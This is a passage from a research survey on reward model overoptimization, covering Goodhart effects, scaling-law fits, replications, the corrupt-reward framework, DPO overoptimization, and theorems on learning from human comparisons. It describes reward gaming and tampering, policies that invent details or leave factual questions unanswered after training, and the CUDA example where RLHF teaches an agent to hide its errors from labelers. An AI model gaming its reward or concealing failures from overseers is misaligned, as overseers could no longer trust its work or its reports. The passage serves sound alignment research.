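Gao and colleagues gave no derivation of their formulas, but later work explains the rising part of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, considered a fixed set of texts with a proxy score for each, and increased the weight of each text in proportion to e^(t × score). This is the form that the ideal policy under a KL penalty takes. For small t, moving the average proxy score up by s standard deviations costs about s²/2 nats, so a budget of KL nats buys a shift of √(2·KL). If the correlation between proxy score and true quality is ρ, true quality moves by ρ times as many of its own standard deviations:

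gain ≈ ρ × √(2·KL).

If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.5, then 0.1 nats of KL divergence raises the true reward by 0.22 standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes four times the divergence. In the best-of-n formula, α therefore behaves like a correlation between the two rewards.

The next term in the expansion is proportional to the KL divergence itself, as βd² is. Its coefficient is

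E[J·Z²] − ⅔·E[J·Z]·E[Z³],

where Z is the proxy score in standard deviations from its mean, J is true quality measured from its own mean, and E is an average over the texts. The first part is negative when texts with extreme proxy scores, in either direction, tend to be worse than average. The second part corrects for a lopsided distribution of scores. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore produce different curves.

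Here the true reward is again human judgment. Choi and colleagues used datasets in which several people had rated each summary, translation or story. They estimated the two coefficients from 30% of the items, and the resulting formula predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than its first term alone. But they checked the formula only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19. They also warn that a negative second term means gains are starting to level off, which need not lead to a decline. The derivation therefore supports the initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curve, but only measurements support the peak, which occurs at several nats or more.

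### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β fall. A modest fall in β matters a great deal because β appears in an exponent in the formulas for the peak's height and position. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.20 to 0.15 raises the peak from 0.90 to 1.55 and moves it from 20 nats to 106.

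More comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655, so new comparisons helped more than extra training. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies did not reach the threshold with fewer comparisons, and they mention that other results inside OpenAI disagreed.

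"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports weak evidence for the hypothesis that two proxy reward models with the same test loss hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could use an ordinary accuracy test to predict how well a reward model will hold up under optimization.

Policy size mattered less than expected, though the comparison covered only two sizes, too few to establish a trend. The 6-billion-parameter and 1.2-billion-parameter policies reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws faster. The larger policy gained less, mainly because it started from better answers.

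Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs. When they added one, it had the early-stopping effect already mentioned, leaving the gold score at any given distance from the base policy unchanged. The penalty did raise the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two.

Replacing the reward model partway through should do more. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the formula gives

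k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is β·d·log k more than a single round gives. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 4.48 from 0.90 to 2.14. Gao and colleagues offered this as a calculation and did not test it, and it must fail at some point, since no number of rounds can improve answers without limit. Stiennon and colleagues already worked in a similar way. The training data for their final reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from two policies that they had optimized against its predecessor.

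### Noise, unfamiliar answers and manipulation

To explain why the proxy and gold scores diverge, Gao and colleagues used a classification of four kinds of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting on a noisy measurement. Let the proxy score be true reward X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected true reward of an answer with proxy score x is

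x × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the errors have a quarter of the variance of true reward, each additional point of proxy score brings an average gain of 0.8 points in true reward. The proxy overstates the improvement, but true reward still rises with the score, so this kind of noise cannot make true reward peak and then fall.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves the policy to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the relation between score and quality no longer holds. A proxy's bias toward length can cause this kind of harm once answers grow longer than those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues attribute the downward bend mainly to this effect. They interpret β as a measure of the extremal effect, and the amount by which α falls below the slope of the proxy score as a measure of the regressional effect.

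The invented best-of-n coefficients show how noise and the bend add up. Suppose the proxy score rises by 1.0 for each unit of d. At d = 2, the proxy score is 2.0 and the gold score is 0.8. Noise accounts for 0.4 of the 1.2 gap between them, and the bend for 0.8. At d = 3, the proxy score is 3.0 and the gold score is 0.6. Noise then accounts for 0.6 of the gap, and the bend for 1.8. The bend's contribution grows with the square of d, so it dominates when optimization is heavy. Real proxy scores were less regular. They eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but Gao and colleagues found no formula that predicted them well.

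In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to look the same in their data as the regressional effect.

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect their experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" to capture this effect, because they thought their models were too weak to carry out such a strategy. They warned that their formulas might break down for models capable of it.

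Attributing β to extremal effects is an interpretation. The peak shows that well-behaved noise can't be the only cause, but as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, badly behaved noise could also produce it. The heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* are an example. The best support for their reading is that β falls as proxy models get larger, as one would expect if larger models handle unfamiliar answers better.

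The gold model, like the proxies, is a GPT-3 model and may share some of their errors. An answer that both score too highly would count as an improvement. The experiment also leaves out labelers' errors. For both reasons, the measured overoptimization may be milder than what occurs in practice.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for it. Let M be the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, and let K be the KL budget, the greatest divergence from the base policy that the developer allows. The best achievable gain in gold reward then grows roughly as

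√min(log M, K).

The number of comparisons or the budget, whichever is smaller, sets the limit, so a developer gains nothing by increasing only the other.

The law comes from a simple model. There is a large universe of responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given response suits any given prompt with probability p, in the way that "rinse with cold water" suits a question about a stained shirt and few other questions. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

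σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about any other response beyond the average. So at best the policy picks the best of the roughly 2pM responses in the data that suit the prompt, and the largest of m normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The part with K follows from a standard inequality: the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K).

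For large M and K, a developer can achieve at least 1/√2, or 71%, of the bound by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which ranks them completely. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law.

If a developer goes from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000, the logarithm of that number doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, so the achievable gain grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Another thousandfold increase would raise it by only 22% more. The first increase also requires doubling the KL budget, from about 7 nats to 14. For best-of-n, that means going from about 2,700 samples per prompt to 2.7 million.

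Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot-comparison site, drew 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and used the gold model to compare the answers in pairs. They trained proxies on anywhere from 600 of these comparisons to all 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

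For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a straight line in √M and 57.1% for one in M, so the returns to data clearly diminish fast. The choice between √log M and log M is much less clear, because log M explained 99.0% and did very slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests favored √log M only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons but separate beyond that range, so the √log M curve is not a reliable guide to the effect of using ten million comparisons.

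The fit also began at 600 comparisons, well below the 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn anything. The newer proxies apparently have no such threshold, perhaps because they start from much better language models.

Several features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from it about data in general. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, and either could have produced the gains. The largest best-of-n budget was about 8 nats, while log M reached 12.6, so whether data or budget set the final peaks depends on p, which was introduced for theoretical convenience and which nobody has measured. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. Their second optimization method reweighted the same 8,192 answers by the exponential formula, as an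 idealized substitute for reinforcement learning.

The theory's more important gap is that it does not produce overoptimization. In the proof, the proxy scores each response at its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Such a proxy is right on average about whatever the policy selects, so the gain can level off but never fall. A trained reward model is not guaranteed to be right in this way. The law describes how high the gain can peak but does not explain why it falls afterward.

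### Later curves, some without a peak

Researchers now routinely use the gold-model design to test new kinds of reward model. In *APLOT* (2025), the gold model had 27 billion parameters, the proxies learned from 40,000 comparisons, and best-of-n ran to 5 nats, about 405 samples. The gold score of the method being tested rose over the whole range. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same test over the same range. Of the three reward models it compares, the standard Bradley-Terry model gave its selected answers the highest proxy scores, but those answers had the lowest gold scores. The size of the difference means little because both papers were written to promote new reward models and the proxy scores were rescaled for comparison. The ordering is what one would expect from Gao and colleagues' results.

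In October 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues published a more thorough replication, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Llama policies against small Qwen and Llama proxies, in all four combinations. Their gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models built on different language model families, which makes it less likely to share one proxy's quirks. As a check, judges from another family, Google's Gemma 4, agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs.

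The proxy score kept rising in these runs, while the gold score rose and then flattened, never falling more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues measured overoptimization as the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not match. In one run, this share was 7% after 50 training steps and 39% after 600. At the end of training, it ranged from 41% to 66% across the four combinations.

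They attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. This explanation agrees with Gao and colleagues' result, and a single run with a looser penalty did show a slightly larger fall (0.067, compared with at most 0.007 under two tighter penalties). Developers who train with an ordinary penalty may therefore never see the part of the curve where true reward falls.

However, a flat average can hide large changes in behavior. Wang and colleagues asked their models about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen policy invented details in 83% of cases and the Llama policy in 95%. After training against the Qwen proxy, which scored confident specifics above admissions of uncertainty, the rates were 97% and 100%. After training against the Llama proxy instead, the rates were 17% and 30%, but the policies also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual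 questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look the answer up. The prompts behind the gold average rarely ask about things that do not exist, so the inventions could hardly affect it.

Wang and colleagues also looked for attempts to influence the scorer directly. They picked 228 pairs of answers with similar gold scores but very different proxy scores, and had a model describe the differences. Formatting, bullet points, closing summaries and disclaimers were common. Self-praise was rare, and no answer addressed the grader. This is consistent with what Gao and colleagues expected of weak models. The policies had fewer than 2 billion parameters and were weak by 2026 standards.

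In other settings the true reward never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy reward. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The policy had moved less than 0.01 nats. A test this small could mislead, but accuracy also fell on a larger test of 320 questions. The final model got 141 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of the original's mistakes. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

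A rise followed by a fall is therefore only one possible shape for the true-reward curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 2025 work by Khalaf and others showing that, depending on the conditions, true reward under best-of-n and similar methods can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The shape depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the kind of answer that optimization makes more common. If the proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, for example, best-of-n loses nothing.

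## Whether the curves confirm the theorem

Training a language model against a reward model fits the 2017 definition of a corrupt reward problem, but the measured curves do not confirm the no-free-lunch theorem (Theorem 11). The theorem concerns an agent's regret in the worst environment of a very large class, while each curve comes from a single environment. The theorem is compatible with true reward rising and then falling, leveling off, or falling from the start. The curves are more useful as evidence about whether the theorem's assumptions describe language models, which for the most part they do not.

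### RLHF as a corrupt reward problem

Everitt and colleagues define the reward corruption problem as learning to optimize the true reward "in spite of potentially corrupt reward data". The parts of a CRMDP correspond to the parts of RLHF as follows.

| CRMDP | RLHF |
|---|---|
| State | A prompt together with a finished answer |
| Action | Writing the answer |
| True reward | How well the answer serves the person who asked |
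| Observed reward | The reward model's score |
| Corruption function | The reward model's error on each answer |
| Agent | The language model and the algorithm that trains it |

Everitt and colleagues point out that a CRMDP can also be defined by its true and observed reward functions, with the corruption as the difference between them. Any two reward functions over the same states therefore make a CRMDP, so it doesn't matter that a corruption function takes the true reward as its input while a reward model receives only text. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) explicitly lists learning from human preferences among the methods that the framework can describe.

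The fit is looser in two places. First, any mismatch between a state's score and its true reward makes the state corrupt, even if the mismatch is harmless. For instance, adding a constant to every score for a prompt would corrupt all of that prompt's states without changing their ranking. Second, a CRMDP has no base policy. Regret compares an agent with the best possible policy, while Gao and colleagues report gains over the base policy. Their curves still show changes in regret, since each point of true reward a policy loses after the peak adds a point to its regret.

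### Two layers of error

A reward model's score can be wrong because it mispredicts the labels or because the labels misrepresent what people want. If S is the score, L the quality that the labels imply and Q the quality that people actually want, then

S − Q = (S − L) + (L − Q).

Gao and colleagues measured only S − L. Their gold model supplied the labels and also served as the true reward, so L − Q was zero by construction. They call this their main limitation. As an example of nonzero L − Q, they mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted the human evaluators' choices perfectly would still have rewarded the apparent grasp.

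More data can reduce S − L. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) argues that with unlimited data from the right distribution and a large enough model, a developer could learn the correct reward function, even if only as a lookup table. This requires sound feedback, and the paper explicitly assumes that machines can learn users' intentions accurately enough.

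Theorem 11 applies more naturally to L − Q. Labelers could give the same labels in two worlds, one where they judge answers correctly and one where certain answers fool them. Training would then produce the same reward model and policy in both worlds, and more labels of the same kind would not show which world was real. The theorem's proof relies on a pair of environments like this. Gao and colleagues' experiment rules out such a pair by treating the gold model as the truth, so their curves measure a different error, which the theorem describes less well.

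### The case for calling it an instance

Everitt and colleagues meant their definition to be broad. Besides the boat race, the shower and wireheading, they give a fourth example that closely resembles a reward model. An agent learns what its supervisor wants by watching the supervisor act, but it systematically misreads one action and concludes that a certain state is much more desirable than it is. Like a reward model that overrates an answer, the agent has drawn a wrong conclusion from human behavior, without any sensor failure or tampering. Everitt and colleagues add that the source of the corruption does not matter in a standard CRMDP.

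The optimizer also behaves like the RL agent in Theorem 16, which settles on the state with the highest observed reward whether or not that reward is correct. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of its n answers, and reinforcement learning moves the policy toward high-scoring answers.

An example from Atari games predates Gao and colleagues' curves by four years. Leike and colleagues present a result from Borja Ibarz and others, who had trained reward models on human feedback about Atari play. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their best run and trained a new agent against it. During training, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the actual game score fell sharply. The true reward here was the game's own score, so the result does not depend on using a second reward model as the true reward.

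These examples are good evidence that overoptimization is reward corruption in the 2017 sense, but weaker evidence for the theorems. The high regret in Theorem 16 comes from an environment where the state the agent likes best is the worst one available, and a reward model trained on real comparisons will seldom be that wrong. Everitt and colleagues also expected agents to get better at exploiting corrupt rewards as they got better at optimizing, but Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes and found no sign of this.

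### Why true reward rises at first

In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, the gold score rises before it falls. Theorem 11 gives no reason to expect the rise. If optimization raises the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.6 in one environment, the same optimization lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 in that environment's mirror image. The average over the two is always 0.5, so an agent that considers them equally likely expects no gain from pursuing the observed reward.

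The initial rise therefore suggests that the environments developers work in are not typical of the theorem's class. In this experiment, the gold model had labeled the proxies' training data, so the proxies contained a lot of information about the true reward before optimization began. But the proxies trained on the least data contained hardly any, and optimizing against them improved the gold score very little. Those proxies are the experiment's closest match to the theorem's setting, where the observed reward need not be related to the true one.

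A label on one answer also provides information about others. When a labeler prefers the short wine-stain answer, training changes the reward model's scores for many similar answers that no labeler has read. The theorem's class allows no such inference. It includes every combination of errors, so a correct reading in the kitchen is no evidence about the reading in the shower.

RLHF doesn't satisfy the conditions of the 2017 paper's positive result either. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can recover the true reward by comparing reports about a state from enough different places. Their proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives the report, as they would with a faulty sensor. A labeler who overrates long answers does so wherever the agent receives the report, so all the reports may share the same error. Everitt and colleagues recognized this limit and suggested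 that other assumptions would probably suit human misjudgments better.

### Small errors and large ones

Another objection is that a reward model is slightly wrong almost everywhere, while the 2017 examples involve a few states with enormous errors. This is true of most answers, but small errors alone could not produce a large fall in true reward. Suppose the score is never off by more than ε, and policy B has a higher average score than policy A. Then

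true reward of B ≥ score of B − ε ≥ score of A − ε ≥ true reward of A − 2ε.

If the score's errors are at most ε and the score keeps rising during training, true reward cannot fall more than 2ε below its peak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and errors of at most 0.05, the largest possible fall is 0.10. A deeper fall means the policy has found answers with larger errors.

On Gao and colleagues' riddle about what is full of holes but holds water, the proxy underrated "A sponge" by 0.25 points and overrated the answer about a tornado by 1.24. A reward model thus fits neither of the assumptions that Everitt and colleagues considered, that errors are small everywhere or that they are confined to a few states. One could amend the second assumption to count a state as corrupt only when its error exceeds some tolerance. The two-state example behind Theorem 16 would still satisfy the amended assumption,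 so an agent that maximizes observed reward would have the same high worst-case regret.

It also matters whether the large errors stand out from their surroundings. Mancuso and colleagues proved that an agent can identify every corrupt state if the corruption is "spiky". They assume that two states can differ in true reward by no more than the distance between them, and that corrupt states violate this rule more than any sound state does. Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate the rule and marks the worst ones as corrupt until no violations remain. It then gives each marked state the lowest reward consistent with the others.

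In one of the gridworlds, a corner cell has an observed reward of 11, although the cell beside it has 7. The true rewards of neighboring cells can differ by at most 1, so the algorithm marks the corner as corrupt and lowers its reward to 6, its true value. An agent trained on the uncorrected rewards collected an average observed reward of 73 and an average true reward of 48. With the algorithm, both averages were 64, the same as for an agent trained on the true reward, though training took 57,000 episodes instead of 31,410.

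This method would probably miss the best-known errors of reward models. As the wine-stain answer gets longer, its score rises a little with each added sentence, so no version's score stands out from the next. Leike and colleagues describe a reason to expect such gradual errors. Common neural networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so the estimated reward can grow toward infinity for extreme inputs. Some errors may be more abrupt, such as those on inputs designed to fool a network, and the method might detect those.

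### Distribution shift as a rival explanation

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. This explanation does not use the theorem. It relies on distribution shift, a common problem in machine learning. Leike and colleagues treat distribution shift as a separate challenge from reward hacking. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, likewise list misspecified reward functions and distributional shifts as separate reasons critics consider reinforcement learning unsafe.

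The two accounts are compatible. A corruption function gives the size of the error in each state but not its cause. Distribution shift provides a cause, and it explains why the errors occur in the states the optimizer moves toward.

However, distribution shift explains more of the evidence. It fits the finding that larger proxies hold up better, which Theorem 11 does not predict. It also suggests collecting new labels on the answers the policy has started to write. For this reason, Leike and colleagues recommend training the reward model alongside the agent, after early experiments in which agents learned to exploit frozen reward models. In the theorem's setting, more readings do not help.

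### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct alignment methods offer a partial test of these explanations, because they train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_base(y)] + a constant for the prompt.

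DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt, so the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the policy's probabilities. Training adjusts the policy until those probabilities predict the labelers' choices. The quantity β log [π(y)/π_base(y)] is called the implicit reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarization data. For each method and size, they tried seven values of β to vary how far the policy could move from the base. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones, and each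 model's win rate replaced the gold score.

Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell for all three methods. Models with a loose constraint often did best after only a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning is d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. It fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, did about equally well. The data thus support a hump-shaped curve, but not one of these two formulas over the other. Even a perfect match would not establish that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason, since many processes produce a hump.

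Direct alignment also differs from the reward-model pipeline in other ways. Gao and colleagues found that test loss seemed to predict, to some extent, how well a reward model would hold up under optimization. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on human preferences did not predict win rate. Model size had a larger effect than Gao and colleagues had found for policy size. But in direct alignment one network is both the policy and the reward model, so this result may correspond to Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxy reward models do better.

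Length again contributed to overoptimization. The implicit reward correlated more strongly with length in weaker models and in those that had to stay closer to the base policy. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example that has three possible answers. One labeler prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. If the base policy makes the first two equally likely, the DPO loss depends only on their relative probability under the trained policy. A policy that gives them 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%. The comparisons do not rule out moving nearly all the probability to an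 answer that nobody has judged.

They also trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference between two sequences. With all three methods, the probability of both sequences fell during training, and the network gave substantial probability to some sequences outside the data.

In both the three-answer example and Theorem 11, the learner's evidence cannot distinguish between several possibilities. In the example, one more comparison, between the third answer and either of the others, would remove much of the ambiguity, whereas no further observation helps under Theorem 11.

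### What the channel would be

A reward channel, as the 2017 title suggests, carries a signal to an agent, which then acts on it. Direct alignment has no such signal, because the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons and never receives a score for its own answers.

One could treat DPO's implicit reward as the observed reward, since a CRMDP requires only two reward functions, but the implicit reward changes whenever the policy does, whereas the corruption function in a CRMDP is fixed. The policy is also always optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty, because DPO defines the reward that way. The model therefore cannot first receive a flawed reward and then learn to exploit it.

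Alternatively, the comparisons themselves could be the channel. Even if they were all correct, however, the model could still get worse by moving probability to answers they do not cover. The error would then come from how the model generalizes, which supports the explanation from limited data over the one in which an agent exploits a faulty signal.

"Channel" can also refer more narrowly to the process that computes the reward. Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with that process. An agent might tamper with the human feedback, the reward model's inputs or code, or the memory that stores the reward. Players of Super Mario World have found a way to run arbitrary code from inside the game, which an agent could in theory use to raise its score. A more accurate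 reward model could reduce gaming, but preventing tampering may require more secure software and hardware.

The overoptimization in the measured curves is gaming. The policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments only wrote text, which a separate program scored, so the curves provide no evidence about wireheading.

### What the authors claimed

Gao and colleagues do not present their results as confirmation of the theorem. They describe overoptimization as a special case of reward hacking, and they cite the 2017 paper only among proposals for reducing it, beside Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers. Rafailov and colleagues cite the same two papers as examples of research on overoptimization in other settings. They themselves explain overoptimization by the ambiguity of a finite set of comparisons.

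*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* appeared a year after the corrupted-reward paper, and Tom Everitt and Shane Legg co-wrote both. It is the closest that anyone behind the theorem has come to endorsing the curves as confirmation. A footnote says that the 2017 paper called reward hacking "reward corruption", and the text presents the Atari curve as an example of reward gaming. Under this classification, a learned reward that rises while true performance falls is therefore reward corruption. The paper does not claim that the curve confirms the theorem. It says that better reward models could in principle solve reward gaming, and it calls the question of whether this would work in practice possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

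Gao and colleagues compared their results to a different model, which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In that model, the proxy leaves out some of the features that people care about, and under certain conditions optimizing the proxy leads to an unlimited loss of true reward. Gao and colleagues noted that the model's curves in toy environments looked very similar to their own.

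## Theorems about rewards learned from human comparisons

If labelers see everything an agent did, follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and compare every pair of outcomes many times, their choices determine the true reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from this earlier result. The theorems closest to the 2017 result each drop one condition: data on every outcome, labelers who see everything, or labels that lean toward the better answer.

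### Low error on the data, high regret afterward

A reward model can pass an accuracy test and still lead training to a terrible policy. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (ICML 2025) worked out when this can happen. They call a distribution of training data safe if every reward model whose average error on it is within a limit ε leads to a policy whose regret is within a limit L. The developer sets both limits. The average error is the gap between learned and true reward, weighted by how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and divided by the range of the true reward. Regret is scaled to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

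One prompt with three possible answers is enough to show the problem. The numbers are invented.

| Answer about the wine stain | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse with cold water | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The same advice after a long preamble | 49% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Soak the shirt in undiluted bleach | 1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The average error is only 0.011 (1% of 1.1), but a policy that maximizes the learned reward recommends bleach every time and has a regret of 1.

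The general proof uses the same construction. Suppose a policy has regret at least L and its answers make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward model can then match the true reward everywhere else, assign too high a reward to that policy's answers, and still stay within the error limit, so the data is unsafe. The idea is similar to that of Theorem 16, which placed two wrong readings where the agent would go.

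Unlike the agent in Theorem 11, this developer has a way out, which is to make the reward model more accurate. In the example, bleach cannot reach the top score unless the average error is at least 0.01. Fluri and colleagues prove that if every answer has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough error guarantees low regret. For a single prompt, it is enough to have an error below

L × (share of the rarest answer) / √2,

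and this limit is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. The difficulty is the share of the rarest answer. If a prompt has a million possible answers, the rarest makes up at most a millionth of the data, so guaranteeing a regret below one half takes an average error below 0.00000035. A paragraph of text has far more than a million possible versions.

Choosing the data differently helps up to a point. If bleach answers made up a tenth of the data instead of a hundredth, the developer could tolerate ten times the error. But the shares must add up to one, so if there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no answers in common, one of them must have a share of ε or less, and no distribution of data is safe. With ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in many languages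 and styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these will hardly ever appear in the training data.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a KL penalty does not remove the problem in RLHF when the compared answers come from the base policy and every prompt has a bad answer that the base policy gives rarely enough. Suppose the base policy recommends bleach once in a million answers, the penalty weight β is 0.05, and the reward model scores bleach 0.92 points above all other answers, which have equal scores. The best penalized policy then recommends bleach 99% of the time. Only about two comparisons in a million would include the bleach answer, so labelers would almost never correct its score. The penalized policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 13.6 nats, slightly less than that of the summarization policies in Stiennon and colleagues' main results.

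These are worst-case results. A dataset counts as unsafe if one bad reward model fits it, even if training would never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often do better than the worst case, and they offer their theorems only as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) has the same limitation. It proves that a proxy can be catastrophic however small its mismatch with true values, but it acknowledges that the proxy in its proof is unnatural and that the theorem does not show how likely such proxies are. As with Theorem 11, the initial rise in the measured curves suggests that outcomes in practice are usually far from the worst case.

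### When labelers see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues drop the assumption that labelers see everything. Their labeler compares two observations, such as log files, forms a belief about what happened in each case, and prefers the observation with the higher expected reward under those beliefs. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the labeler had seen everything, so even with unlimited data it learns how good each outcome looks to the labeler and trains the agent to produce outcomes that look good.

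In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, a software package for Nvidia chips. It can install the package normally, so that any error appears in the log, add a command that discards error messages, or skip the installation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 2, skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. A labeler who finds no mention of CUDA in the log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the installation, so the labeler values that log at −0.2.

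| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as it looks to the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 0.9 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.2 |

RLHF would train this agent to hide its errors, but a more suspicious labeler would prevent that. With these numbers, normal installation looks best once the labeler thinks a silent log is more likely than not to hide a failure. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing normally at exactly the threshold they had calculated.

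A labeler's suspicion can also do harm. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can choose to print a long log that the labeler would prefer not to read. If the labeler assumes that no message means the agent skipped the installation, RLHF trains the agent to print the log.

Theorem 4.5 states that one of these two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. (It assumes that each state always produces the same observation.) The reasoning takes only a few lines. For any policy,

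apparent reward − true reward = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy that looks best to labelers has a higher apparent reward than the truly best policy but a lower true reward, so the gap between its apparent and true reward is larger. Labelers must therefore overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, and they call the second overjustification when reducing the underestimation lowers true reward. The argument also applies to direct preference optimization, because that method is fitted to the same human choices.

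A developer who knew exactly what labelers believe when they see each log could correct for their limited view, but sometimes only partly. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. Suppose labelers who see that log think there is a 20% chance that error messages were off. If the true reward for success were 4 points higher with messages off and 1 point lower with messages on, the labelers' expected reward would change by 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so they would make the same choices as before. The developer therefore couldn't tell these two reward functions apart with any amount of feedback, even though they may favor different policies.

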